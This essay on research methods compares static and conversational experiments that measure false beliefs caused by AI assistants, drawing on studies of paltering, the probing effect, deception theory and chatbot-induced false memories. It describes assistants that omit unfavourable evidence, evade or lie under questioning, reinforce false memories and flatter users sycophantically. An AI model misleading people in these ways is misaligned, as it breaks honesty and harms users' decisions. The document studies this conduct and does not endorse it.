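# Reading a fixed answer or holding a conversation: two ways to measure the false beliefs AI assistants cause

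## The two designs and what each one measures

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude sometimes give answers that leave people believing false things, and researchers measure how often this happens by running experiments on volunteers. In a static design, participants read a fixed text that an AI system wrote and cannot reply to it. In an interactive design, participants exchange messages with a live assistant and can ask follow-up questions. The two designs can give different results for the same misleading material, and researchers disagree about why.

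In an invented example, someone who sleeps badly asks an assistant whether a certain food supplement works. In two small trials, people who took the supplement fell asleep sooner than people who took a placebo. Four larger trials found no difference, and all six together show no benefit. The assistant replies that in two placebo-controlled trials people fell asleep sooner with the supplement, and that few of them reported side effects. Both claims are true, but the assistant leaves out the four larger trials, and the person comes away thinking that the supplement works.

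That makes the answer misleading, because it leads readers to a false belief. True statements can do this as well as false ones if they are selective or suggestive. Research on advertising reached this view decades before today's AI assistants. *Identifying Misleading Advertising* (Russo, Metcalf and Stephens, 1981) discusses a made-up commercial for "Eradicold" pills, which urges listeners to get through a whole winter without colds and to take the pills as directed. The commercial clearly implies that the pills prevent colds but never says so. The paper therefore defines an advertisement as misleading if people who saw it hold more false beliefs than a comparison group, whether or not the advertisement is literally true.

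### From the first rating to the last

In the static version of the supplement experiment, a participant first reads a short neutral description of the product. The participant then rates the statement "Trials show that this supplement improves sleep" on a slider from 0 to 100. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used this kind of slider to study belief in conspiracy theories, with 0 for "definitely false", 50 for "uncertain" and 100 for "definitely true". Suppose the participant chooses 45. The next page shows the assistant's answer, which is worded the same for everyone, and the participant can't reply to it. The participant then rates the statement again and chooses 70. Before the session ends, the researchers explain what the answer left out.

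The interactive version is identical up to the first rating. Then a chat window opens and the participant types a question. The assistant has instructions, hidden from the participant, to mention only the two favourable trials. Each message from the participant and the assistant's reply make up one turn. In the next turn, the participant might ask about the dose or whether any trial found no effect. The assistant might then admit the failed trials, change the subject or lie, depending on the model and its instructions. After a set number of turns or minutes, the slider returns.

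Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They showed participants two fictitious supplements, one stronger but with more risk of side effects, and had them mark their preference on a scale from 0 to 100. Some participants then turned over static cards with invented reviews from a focus group, while others chatted with the model Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. Both the cards and the model gave a partial picture that favoured one product. After a final rating, participants could give up part of their bonus payment for a few days' supply of the supplement they had chosen. This health task was one of three in a set of studies with 10,101 people; the others covered finance and public policy. But the scale only measured preference between the products. A person can come to prefer a supplement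 without believing anything false about it, so an experiment on false beliefs needs to ask about a statement that the evidence can settle.

A static experiment measures the effect of a text, while an interactive experiment measures the effect of an assistant with certain instructions. The interactive effect includes what each participant chose to ask, what the assistant replied, and anything the exchange itself adds. Participants in a chat also usually read more words and meet more arguments. If they end up with more false beliefs than participants who read a static text, the extra material may be the whole reason.

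To separate the effect of format from that of content, researchers try to give both formats the same facts and arguments. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) generated its static text with a prompt similar to the live chatbot's, including the same kind of randomly chosen persona and opinions, but limited the model to one paragraph per question. Scripted chatbots allow tighter control, as do yoked transcripts, in which one participant reads the record of another's conversation.

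Most early studies of AI-written text were static. In their 2024 survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, since extended to papers from October 2025, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues attribute this to single messages being relatively easy to test. Studies of live conversation became common from about 2024. One early example, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), tested what people remembered after a chatbot interviewed them as witnesses for 10 to 20 minutes.

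### Why an induced belief is a difference between groups

The answer may not have caused all 25 points of the participant's move from 45 to 70 on the slider. People reconsider when they see a question again, and some guess what the researchers hope to find. Regression to the mean can also change ratings. If an experiment admits only people with high first ratings, some will have rated above their usual level, and their second ratings will tend to fall whatever they read in between.

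Costello and his co-authors had to deal with this because they kept only participants who rated their conspiracy theory at 50 or higher. In the second of their two experiments, they therefore had a control group of 203 of the 903 participants talk with the AI about cats and dogs, firefighters, or the American medical system instead. Any change in this group's ratings came from something other than the AI's arguments against the conspiracy theory.

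The induced belief is the change that remains after subtracting the control group's change:

induced belief = (after − before, exposed group) − (after − before, control group)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average rating of the supplement rises from 45 to 70 among people who saw the answer and from 45 to 49 among people who saw nothing about it. The answer then raised belief by 25 − 4 = 21 points. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so in a large experiment the final ratings alone would give nearly the same estimate. The first ratings mainly make the estimate more precise. This calculation can't be done for a single participant, because nobody can observe what that person would have believed without the answer.

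The same subtraction works for shares of people. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues had people read propaganda articles written by GPT-3, an early language model. Of those who read an article, 43.5% agreed with its thesis, compared with 24.4% of people who had read nothing. The articles raised agreement by about 19 percentage points, which is less than half of the total agreement among their readers.

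The harm a study detects depends heavily on what the control group sees. Russo and colleagues compared each of ten magazine advertisements with no advertisement and also with a corrected version. The corrected version of a banana advertisement, for example, changed the calorie count from 85 to the true figure of 101. Two of the ten advertisements added to consumers' false beliefs. Four others exploited false beliefs that consumers already held, which a comparison with no advertisement would have missed. For the supplement, the equivalent of the corrected advertisement is an accurate answer that reports all six trials. Comparing the misleading answer with the accurate one separates the harm of the omission from the effect of reading anything about the supplement.

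### The four-cell experiment

To learn whether format changes that harm, researchers need to test accurate and misleading answers in both formats, so they randomly assign each participant to one of the four combinations.

| | Static format | Interactive format |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate answer** | Reads a fixed answer that reports all six trials | Talks with an assistant whose instructions are to report all six trials |
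| **Misleading answer** | Reads a fixed answer that reports only the two favourable trials | Talks with an assistant whose instructions are to report only the two favourable trials |

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) used this layout to study false memories. The 180 participants first saw an article. Four groups then either read an honest or a misleading summary of it or discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot. A fifth group did neither.

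The usual outcome in the misleading cells is false acceptance, the share of participants who adopt a false claim that the assistant advanced:

false acceptance = participants who adopt the false claim ÷ participants to whom the assistant advanced it

When participants rate a claim on a slider, researchers must decide what counts as adopting it, such as a final rating above 50. This cut-off does not reflect how far a rating moved, so a participant who goes from 49 to 51 counts as adopting the claim, while one who goes from 10 to 48 does not.

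False acceptance is also different from induced belief, since some people would have adopted the claim anyway. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, allowed for this in experiments on reasoning questions with two possible answers. They assumed that a participant with confidence *c* in one answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, would switch to the other by chance with probability (1 − *c*)/2, which is zero for someone who is certain and one half for someone with no idea. In their first experiment, 82% of participants switched to the assistant's false answer on the final question. Participants had been very unsure about that question, and chance switching alone would have produced about 40%.

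In the four-cell experiment the accurate cells supply the baseline. Some people there will believe that the supplement works although the assistant has told them about the failed trials. Subtracting their share from false acceptance gives the harm of the misleading answer within one format, and subtracting again compares the formats:

contrast = (misleading − accurate, interactive) − (misleading − accurate, static)

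The figures below are invented.

| Invented figures | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer: share who believe the false claim that the supplement works | 20% | 16% |
| Misleading answer: share who believe it (false acceptance) | 40% | 50% |
| Accurate answer: share who accept its true claim that the trials show no benefit | 55% | 76% |

The misleading answer adds 40 − 20 = 20 percentage points of false belief in the static format and 50 − 16 = 34 in the interactive format, so the contrast is +14 points. This estimate needs many participants because it combines the random error of four groups. With 200 people in each group, the 95% margin of error would be about 12 points either way, and the confidence interval would barely exclude zero. With 36 in each group, as when 180 people are split equally into five groups, the margin would be about 29 points.

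Each of the three views about format predicts a different value for the contrast. People who think asking questions protects participants expect it to be negative, because a participant who can ask whether any trial failed may learn what a fixed text leaves out. Those who think conversation strengthens the false belief expect it to be positive, because each further turn lets the assistant add to its one-sided account and answer the participant's doubts.

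The remaining view is that the content determines what people come to believe, so the contrast between the formats should be close to zero once both carry the same facts and arguments. Costello and colleagues found some support for this view. Conspiracy beliefs still fell when they replaced the dialogue with a single message tailored to what the participant had written. But their AI was arguing against beliefs the researchers considered mistaken, and a result about corrections may not apply to an answer that hides failed trials.

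### False acceptance and discernment can rise together

The last row of the invented table has played no part so far. It matters because a person could avoid every false claim by believing nothing, and would then miss the accurate answers too. Discernment takes both into account:

discernment = acceptance of true claims − acceptance of false claims

Discernment is 55 − 40 = 15 points in the static format and 76 − 50 = 26 in the interactive format. Conversation raised false acceptance by 10 points and discernment by 11. Researchers would report that conversation does harm if they recorded only false acceptance, but that it helps people judge if they recorded only discernment. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in part of their data, so the possibility is not just hypothetical.

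Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, explain how this can happen. People may accept a false claim because they cannot tell it from a true one, or because they accept most of what they hear. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, estimates the two separately. Its index *d′* measures how well people tell true claims from false ones, and its index *c* measures how reluctant they are to accept any claim. In the invented data, *d′* is 0.38 for readers and 0.71 for participants in the conversation, while *c* is 0.06 for readers and −0.35 for participants in the conversation. The participants in the conversation are therefore better than readers at telling accurate answers from misleading ones, but they also accept both more readily.

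Discernment can improve less ambiguously, through lower belief in false claims alone. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), participants rated claims from 1 to 7. Average belief in false claims was 3.03 without a briefing and 2.80 after the full one, while belief in true claims stayed at about 5.1. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend using discernment as the main outcome but also reporting its two parts, since very different changes in belief can produce the same discernment score.

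They also point out that a plain subtraction treats one false belief as doing as much harm as one true belief does good. Researchers may choose other weights, provided they fix them before seeing the data. If a false belief counts *w* times as much as a true one, the invented score is 55 − 40*w* for the static format and 76 − 50*w* for conversation, so conversation scores higher only while *w* is below 2.1. A weight in that range may be reasonable for a harmless sleeping aid. If people take the supplement in place of a medicine they need, a false belief could easily deserve a higher weight, and the static format would be safer.

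## The case that follow-up questions protect people

When an answer misleads with true statements, the reader draws a false conclusion from them. A reader who can reply can ask about that conclusion directly. People who expect conversation to protect participants think one well-chosen question can often correct the false belief.

### How a question reaches what the answer left out

In the supplement example, the assistant mentions only the two favourable trials. The philosopher Paul Grice's "Logic and Conversation" (1975) describes how listeners draw an unstated conclusion from such an answer. They assume that a speaker is cooperating and will give as much information as the question needs. A cooperative speaker who was asked whether the supplement works would mention any failed trials they knew of. The assistant mentioned none, so the person concludes that no trial failed and that the supplement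 works.

Nobody has stated that conclusion, and rereading the answer doesn't reveal the trials it left out. In a static design, nobody has to confirm or deny what the reader inferred.

Now suppose the person can reply and asks, "Did any trials find that it didn't help?" The assistant can correct the inference by saying, "Yes, four larger trials found no difference, and all six together show no benefit." It can evade the question by saying, "Both of the trials I mentioned compared the supplement with a placebo, and people fell asleep sooner in both." Or it can lie and say, "No, every trial so far has found a benefit."

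The correction removes the basis for the false belief. The evasion contains neither a yes nor a no, so an attentive person can ask again, and a second evasion is harder to miss. The lie may well convince the person, but it states the false claim for the first time, so the person can look it up, and one failed trial is enough to refute it. In the static format, the false belief survives without any further effort by the assistant, whereas in a conversation with someone who asks the right question, it survives only if the assistant evades, which the person might notice, or lies, which the person might check.

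### What happens when buyers and sellers ask

Much of the relevant evidence comes from bargaining between people, where one side often has information the other wants. Schweitzer and Croson (1999), in *Curtailing Deception*, ran two negotiation studies, one with 80 participants and one with 74 pairs. Direct questions reduced deception, especially lies of omission, where the informed party keeps quiet. But they may also have increased outright lies. In one negotiation over a computer with a faulty hard drive, sellers never told buyers about the fault unless the buyers asked a direct question.

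A buyer who doesn't ask is in much the same position as someone reading a fixed answer, so the hard-drive result strongly supports the view. The possible increase in lies is harder to judge. A buyer who tests the computer before paying can expose a lie more easily than silence, because the lie gives them a specific statement to test. But a lie is probably worse than silence for a buyer who takes the seller's word, since it settles a doubt that silence would have left open.

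Schweitzer later studied evasive replies with Rogers, Zeckhauser and other colleagues. *Artful Paltering* (2016) defines paltering as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". Both the assistant's first answer about the supplement and its evasion fit this definition. Of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, while 21% said the same of lying outright.

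People were also more willing to mislead with a true statement than to lie when money was at stake. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer emailed to ask whether the car had ever had problems. One group could tell the truth or lie that the car had never had problems. The other group could tell the truth or palter by saying that the car drove smoothly and had started without trouble in freezing weather the week before. The lie gave an 80% chance of a one-dollar bonus, the palter 60% and the truth 30%. Although the lie paid better, only 55% of the first group chose it, while 71% of the second group chose the palter.

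When the only alternative was a lie, 45% told the truth, but only 29% did when they could palter. This suggests that a question is more effective if it leaves no room for a true but evasive reply. "Has it ever failed to start?" would have been a better question than "Has it ever had problems?", because replying that the car rides smoothly or started on a cold morning would plainly not answer it.

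A face-to-face experiment tested how an evasion affects the person who asked. The researchers had 80 students play the owner of a piece of land that was worth far more for commercial development than for housing. Each student negotiated with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers and who planned to build commercially. The instructions prompted the students to ask, "Are you going to use the property for commercial development?" Depending on the condition, the buyer told the truth, lied that the land was for housing, or paltered, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

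| Buyer's reply to the direct question | Sellers who believed the buyer would build commercially | Average lowest price sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The students had asked the right question, and the palter still misled nearly all of them. Before they learned the truth, they trusted the paltering buyer about as much as the honest one.

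These numbers count against the simplest version of the view, that asking is enough. But the experiment tests only part of the argument. The researchers told every student to ask, so there was no comparison group that asked nothing. They also fixed the buyer's reply in advance, so a direct question couldn't change what the other side said, which is partly how asking is supposed to help. The experiment does show that people can easily mistake an evasion for an answer.

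Longer exchanges did not prevent this in another of their experiments. Pairs of participants negotiated the same kind of sale in an online chat for about eight minutes, and the sellers were free to press for a yes or a no. The researchers told some buyers to palter about their plans and others to answer honestly. Among the 98 pairs analyzed, 83% of the sellers whose buyers were told to palter wrongly believed afterwards that the land was for housing. So did 38% of the sellers whose buyers were told to be honest, partly because a fifth of those buyers paltered anyway.

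Better questions may help. Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018) compared ways of phrasing them in *Eliciting the Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth*. In face-to-face job recruitment meetings, questions that presumed a problem drew out more unfavourable information than general questions or questions that presumed all was well. For the supplement, that would mean asking "Which trials found no effect?" instead of "What else can you tell me about the trials?" A third study traced the difference to such questions making the person asking seem assertive and already informed. People also thought less of someone who asked assertively about uncommon behaviour, though that should matter less to someone questioning a machine.

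An AI assistant doesn't negotiate for a bonus, and its honesty under questioning depends on its training and instructions. The rates at which human sellers admitted faults, paltered or lied are therefore little help in predicting what an assistant will do. The results for listeners should apply better to assistants, because the person who has to notice an evasion is human in both cases.

### Taking part and listening in

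Conversation might also protect people even when it doesn't expose a mistake or a lie. In "Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers" (1989), the psychologists Michael Schober and Herbert Clark had one person tell another, the addressee, how to arrange 12 unfamiliar figures. The addressee could respond. An overhearer heard the whole conversation and tried to arrange the same figures, but couldn't speak to either of them. Overhearers arranged the figures less accurately than addressees did.

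The explanation comes from Clark's broader work on conversation. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) argues that besides uttering the right sentence, a speaker works with the addressee to try to establish that the addressee has understood it "well enough for current purposes". An addressee who is lost can keep the speaker from moving on until the description makes sense. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) give the example of a listener who checks, "you mean the small metal thing shaped like an L?" Once the addressee is satisfied, the speaker moves on, and an overhearer who is still confused has no way to ask for more.

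Someone who reads a yoked transcript of another participant's conversation is an overhearer, so Schober and Clark's result predicts that they will understand less than the person who took part. The prediction is weaker for an ordinary static answer, because its author wrote it for readers who can't reply and could try to anticipate their difficulties, whereas the speakers in the experiment were talking to someone else.

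Applying the result to misleading answers raises a more serious difficulty. In the experiment, both partners wanted the figures in the right order, so understanding the speaker meant getting the order right. But a person who understands perfectly what a misleading assistant means to convey about the supplement comes away with the false idea that it works. The addressee's advantage protects people only if they use it to ask about what the answer leaves out. Someone who asks how many capsules to take may understand the assistant's advice better and be no less misled.

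The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber give a different reason to expect better judgement in a conversation. In "Why Do Humans Reason?" (2011), they argue that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge other people's arguments. People tend to accept weak reasons when they are producing them for something they already think, but they are more demanding when someone else argues for a conclusion they doubt. A person thinking alone therefore mostly collects support for a first impression, while people in a discussion have to answer each other's objections, which gives the better argument a chance to win.

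Some of the clearest support comes from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people decide which of four cards they must turn over to test a rule. David Moshman and Molly Geil gave it to 143 students in "Collaborative Reasoning" (1998). Of the students who worked alone, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of the groups that discussed it.

In the supplement case, Mercier's account suggests that a reader who is pleased to have found a remedy will think of reasons why two trials are enough. In a conversation, the same person could object that two trials are not many and then judge the assistant's defence. But everyone in Moshman and Geil's groups could see all four cards in the puzzle, so a good argument was enough to reveal the answer. Reasoning cannot reveal four trials about the supplement that the person has never heard of. For the conversation to reveal them, the person again has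 to ask about the missing evidence and the assistant has to answer. Mercier and Sperber's theory is also about groups whose members hold and defend different views, and an assistant that follows the person's lead may offer no opposition.

### What has to go right

Follow-up questions therefore protect people only if the person senses that something is missing and asks about it, and the assistant then gives either a true answer or one the person can recognise as evasive or false.

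The hardest part of asking a useful follow-up question may be noticing what an answer leaves out. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, argues in *Deception and Deception Detection* that people assume honesty by default and stop only in certain situations. A fluent answer that cites two placebo-controlled trials gives them little reason to stop. They might still ask about other trials if they know that companies often advertise their best ones, but without that knowledge they may not think to ask.

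A small calculation shows how the conditions combine. Let *q* be the share of misled participants who ask the question that targets the gap. Of these, a share *h* get an honest correction, *e* get an evasion and *l* get a lie. Let *n*ₑ and *n*ₗ be the chances that they notice the evasion or the lie, and assume that anyone who notices drops the false belief. Then:

share of misled participants protected = *q* × (*h* + *e* × *n*ₑ + *l* × *n*ₗ)

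Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 of every 100 people would believe the false claim after reading the static answer, and that 30% of those 40 would ask the right question in a conversation. Of those who ask, 50% get a correction, 30% get an evasion, which they notice 40% of the time, and 20% get a lie, which they notice 10% of the time. If a correction or a noticed evasion or lie protects them, the share protected is 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.12 + 0.02), or about 19%, and false acceptance falls from 40% to about 32%. Even an assistant that always answered honestly could not bring it below 28%, because 70% of the people misled by the static answer would never ask.

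The formula also shows why an experiment may overstate the protection if researchers tell every participant to ask a particular question, which sets *q* to 1. The experiment can show that a good question works, but outside the laboratory many people may never ask it.

### The probing effect

Research on lie detection casts doubt on the formula's assumption that asking a question can only help. Levine and McCornack (2001), in *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect*, review several studies in which questioning a speaker did not make anyone better at detecting lies but did make the speaker seem more honest, whether or not the speaker was lying. They call this increase in perceived honesty the probing effect.

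*The Effect of Probing on Deceivers and Truthtellers* (Buller, Comstock and colleagues, 1989) reports on 148 interviews in which one student asked another for true-or-false answers to a personality test. The student answering had been told either to be honest or to lie throughout. After a minute, half of the interviewers began asking for the reasons behind each answer and continued until they understood them. These interviewers rated the other student's honesty at 11.25 on average, compared with 10.19 among those who did not ask for reasons. The increase did not depend on whether the student was lying.

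Buller and colleagues suggested that liars notice they are under suspicion and adjust their behaviour to look sincere, an idea that later became part of interpersonal deception theory. Levine and McCornack tested this by holding the speakers' behaviour constant. They filmed students giving true and false answers about their attitudes, with an interviewer asking each of them to say a little more. They then edited the soundtrack so that the interviewer sounded supportive in one version and openly doubted the answer in another, and they removed the follow-up question from a third. The 337 people who watched one of the tapes judged the speakers more honest when they heard a question. The speakers looked and sounded the same on every tape, so changes in their behaviour could not explain the difference. After two further studies, one of them ambiguous, the researchers favoured the explanation that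 people use a mental shortcut and find a speaker more believable simply because someone has questioned the speaker.

If the same thing happens with AI assistants, a person who asks about the failed trials and gets a smooth evasion may trust the assistant more than someone who never asked. In the invented example, 60 of every 100 people did not believe the false claim at first, and 18 of those 60 ask about the trials. Suppose the assistant never admits the failed trials, but evades the question 60% of the time and lies 40% of the time. Noticing the evasion or lie leads about 3 of the 12 misled people who ask to drop the false belief. But about 13 of the 18 doubters who ask don't notice it. If the reply persuades more than about a quarter of those 13, follow-up questions increase false acceptance overall.

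The best reply to this objection is that the interviewers in Buller's study had no facts to check the answers against, because they were strangers asking about private opinions. A liar can respond to a probe like "Tell me a little more about why you answered it that way" as easily as an honest person can. The interviewers also had no idea that anyone might be lying. When the researchers told them afterwards that the speaker might have lied and asked for a simple verdict of truth or lie, those who had probed were no more likely than the others to believe the speaker. Buller and colleagues thought that background knowledge and suspicion might make probing more useful. Unlike the interviewers' probes, "Did any trials find no effect?" has a true answer that someone other than the assistant can confirm.

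Levine likewise distinguishes the probing effect, which comes from the mere act of questioning, from the effect of strategic questions, which can improve accuracy. *Diagnostic Utility* (Levine, Blair and Clare, 2014) reports six studies using questions that were expected to help or hinder people in judging whether someone was lying. In the last study, accuracy ranged from 32% to 73% depending on the questions, where guessing would give about 50%. *Deception detection and question effects* (Levine, 2023) reports a similar range, from around 30% to 65%, among 81 South Korean students who judged interviews with Americans. So the right questions do help, but the wrong ones can make people less accurate than guessing. Medical Xpress (2014) quotes Levine as saying that bad questions "can make honest people appear guilty".

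Expert questioners can do better still. Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, describes two studies by Levine's team in which students could cheat in a quiz for money. In the first, a professional interrogator spoke to 33 students for about four minutes each and identified all four cheaters, who confessed by the end. In the second, five US federal agents conducted 89 interviews, 40 of which involved cheating. They got confessions in 34 of those 40 and judged whether cheating had occurred with at least 94.7% accuracy.

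These results overstate how well an ordinary user of an AI assistant would do by asking follow-up questions. The questioners were professionals who could threaten the students. In the first study, the interrogator warned of an investigation if a student had cheated to sabotage the research, and suggested that cheating for money would not be so bad. An assistant instructed to hide the failed trials has no such reason to confess, and it can keep evading questions however long the person asks.

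The studies also tested people who only watched the recordings. In the first study, 136 students watched them and were right 92.7% of the time. That was only slightly better than calling everyone honest, which would have been right for 29 of the 33 students interviewed, or 88%. In the second study, calling everyone honest would have been right for only 55% of the interviews, but 34 new viewers were right 93.6% of the time. The viewers did nearly as well as the agents who had asked the questions, because they could use the revealing answers that good questions had drawn out.

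Schober and Clark's overhearers, by contrast, did worse than the people who took part. The two findings lead to different predictions for yoked transcripts. If questions protect people by bringing out the missing facts, someone who reads a transcript in which another participant asked about the failed trials should be protected almost as well as that participant. If questions protect people by letting them clear up their own confusion, the reader should remain more misled than the participant.

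## The case that conversation deepens false beliefs

A person who replies to a misleading answer also reveals what they doubt. In the supplement example, someone might type, "Two trials doesn't sound like many." The assistant can respond to that doubt, which the writer of a fixed answer could only guess at. If it stresses that both trials used a placebo, for instance, the person may end up more convinced than anyone who only read a fixed answer. People who think conversation deepens false beliefs expect replies like this to do more harm than follow-up questions do good.

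### What a deceiver gains from a reply

In the 1990s, communication researchers Judee Burgoon and David Buller, who had also run the interviews on probing, made this argument about human liars in their interpersonal deception theory. Its interactivity principle holds that deception works differently depending on how freely the two sides can respond to each other. In a highly interactive exchange, both people send and receive messages, what each says depends on what the other has just said, and replies arrive immediately. A chat with an AI assistant has all of these features, which a static answer lacks.

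Burgoon, Buller and Floyd (2001), in *Does Participation Affect Deception Success?*, give several reasons why dialogue should help a deceiver. Talking creates rapport and trust, which make the listener readier to believe. The listener's reactions show the deceiver what to repair. Listeners may also fill gaps in the lie with plausible explanations of their own, and they have less attention left for checking the story because they have to keep up their side of the conversation. Lying while holding a conversation is hard, so liars may perform badly at first, but Burgoon and colleagues predict that they improve as the exchange goes on.

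To test this, the researchers recruited 64 students. Half of them brought a friend, and the researchers paired the others with strangers. One member of each pair, the sender, answered questions on cards about topics such as a recent mistake or the most unpleasant job they had done. A coloured number on some cards was a secret signal to give less than the whole truth, whether by lying outright, staying vague or leaving things out. Half of the pairs discussed each topic freely. In the other half, the sender went through all the cards while the partner listened silently. The partners didn't know about the deception. Afterwards they watched recordings of one truthful and one deceptive answer and rated how clear, direct and fluent each was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

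| | Truthful answers | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue** | 5.27 | 5.26 |
| **Monologue** | 5.03 | 4.57 |

Deceptive answers came across as worse than truthful ones in a monologue, but partners rated the two almost exactly alike in a dialogue. Friends also felt more rapport in dialogue than in monologue (5.14 vs. 4.68). Strangers felt slightly more rapport in dialogue at first, but the difference was gone by the next topic.

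The evidence that dialogue made deception harder to detect is weaker. Partners rated the truthfulness of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared these ratings with the sender's own. Across both formats, partners were off by an average of 4.6 to 6.0 points when the sender was deceiving them, compared with 1.4 to 2.5 points when the sender was truthful. They did worst early in deceptive dialogues, but the key difference between the formats was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (*p* = 0.077).

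Senders may also have deceived less in dialogue. By their own ratings, their truthful and deceptive answers differed by 6.05 points in dialogue and 7.65 points in monologue, although the gap between formats could be due to chance. Burgoon and her co-authors suggest that conversation may have led senders to reveal more of the truth, or that senders may have mixed in true details to make their deceptions more believable. The first explanation fits the view that questions protect listeners. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to control what the deceiver does in both formats.

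### People who took part and people who watched

Another way to test the theory, which follows the same logic as a yoked transcript, is to keep the deceiver's words the same and compare the person in the conversation with someone who only watches it. In *Interpersonal deception II* (Buller, Strzyzewski and Hunsaker, 1991), fifty observers each watched two recorded interviews in which the person answering either told the truth or deceived the interviewer. The interviewers believed more of what they heard than the observers did and were worse at detecting deception. *The Effects of Participation on the Ability to Judge Deceit* (Dunbar, Ramirez and Burgoon, 2003) also found that people in a conversation judged the speaker more leniently and less accurately than observers did.

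These findings predict that someone who reads a yoked transcript of another participant's conversation with a misleading assistant should be less misled than that participant, because the reader hasn't built rapport with the assistant or had to think of replies. Schober and Clark's work on overhearers predicts the opposite.

A much larger body of evidence supports only half of this. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgements*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined the results of 206 documents on lie detection. In five experiments, people judged the person they were talking with to be more truthful than observers did, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But in 11 experiments on accuracy, the people in the conversation did slightly better than observers, though the difference was not significant.

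Taking part therefore seems to make people more trusting without making them worse at telling truth from lies. In signal detection terms, the index *c* falls and *d′* stays about the same, so people accept both false and accurate answers more often.

It's uncertain how much of this applies to AI assistants. The people in these experiments spoke aloud, usually face to face, and dialogue helped the deceivers partly by making their manner smoother and more relaxed, but a language model writes fluently in either format. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people are reluctant to imply that someone they are talking with is a liar, and they may be less reluctant with software. But feedback should matter at least as much with an assistant, because it can read every doubt the person types.

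### False memories of a robbery and of an article

The witness-interview study, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, is one of the most direct tests with AI. Its 200 participants watched a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop. Three of the four groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions about it, five of which presupposed a false detail. One was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", but the robbers had arrived on foot.

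One group answered the questions in an online survey. Another answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot, which did not comment on their answers. A third group talked with a generative chatbot, which asked the same questions but had instructions to agree with each answer and reinforce it. If a participant said there had been a camera, the chatbot called the answer correct, mentioned the car again and added that the camera had probably recorded it. The control group skipped this stage. All four groups then took a memory test and repeated it a week later.

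| Share of the five false details that participants remembered as real | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The survey and the scripted chatbot had nearly the same content, because both groups read the same questions. Their results on the first day differed by 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance, so there is little evidence that moving the questions into a chat window made a difference.

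The generative chatbot produced significantly more false memories than either. But its replies also repeated the false details, invented new ones and praised participants for confirming them. A survey that printed the same comments after each answer might have produced as many, but no group received one. Participants also answered questions rather than asking them, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when people question a chatbot.

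The researchers emphasise that the false memories from the generative chatbot lasted. Their share stayed almost the same for a week, but the control group's share nearly doubled. Measured against the control group, the generative chatbot's effect fell over the week from about 26 percentage points to 16, and the scripted chatbot's from 16 to 8. Participants who had talked with the generative chatbot were still more confident in their false memories after a week than the control group or the scripted chatbot's group.

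"Slip Through the Chat", the five-group experiment with 180 people, comes closer to the comparison needed here because it included both a misleading text and a misleading chatbot. Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave each participant an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the United Kingdom. After reading a summary of the article or discussing it with the model GPT-4o, participants said whether each of 15 points, ten real and five false, had appeared in the original.

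*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that participants who had talked with the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest real ones, both of which lower discernment. The misleading summary led to slightly more false memories than the honest versions, but that difference could have been due to chance.

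This is evidence that conversation deepens the harm, but the two misleading conditions may also have differed in how much misinformation they contained. A discussion can return to a false point several times and add details to it, while a summary has room to state it once. Having a second group read the transcripts of the discussions would have separated the effect of taking part from that of extra misinformation. With only 36 people in each group, the size of the difference is also very uncertain.

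The participants who talked with the misleading chatbot were less confident in what they remembered than the other groups that used the AI. They may have been confused about what they had read rather than convinced of something false. In the witness study, by contrast, the misleading questions made people more confident in their false memories.

Misremembering an article is also different from holding a false belief about the world. A participant could wrongly remember that the article contained the chatbot's claim and still think the claim is false, or believe the claim and correctly remember that it came from the chatbot. People have little reason to care whether a robber in a video came by car. Someone deciding whether to buy a supplement has more reason to check what the assistant tells them, but has no memory of the trials to compare it with.

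### When the false belief comes from the user

In both memory experiments, the researchers chose the false details in advance. An assistant can also cause false beliefs without steering towards any particular claim, by agreeing with whatever the user already thinks, which researchers call sycophancy. Unlike a fixed answer, which is the same for everyone, a sycophantic assistant can change what it says to suit each user. It might mention the two favourable trials to someone who writes, "I've heard this supplement really works," and the four failed ones to someone who asks whether it's a scam.

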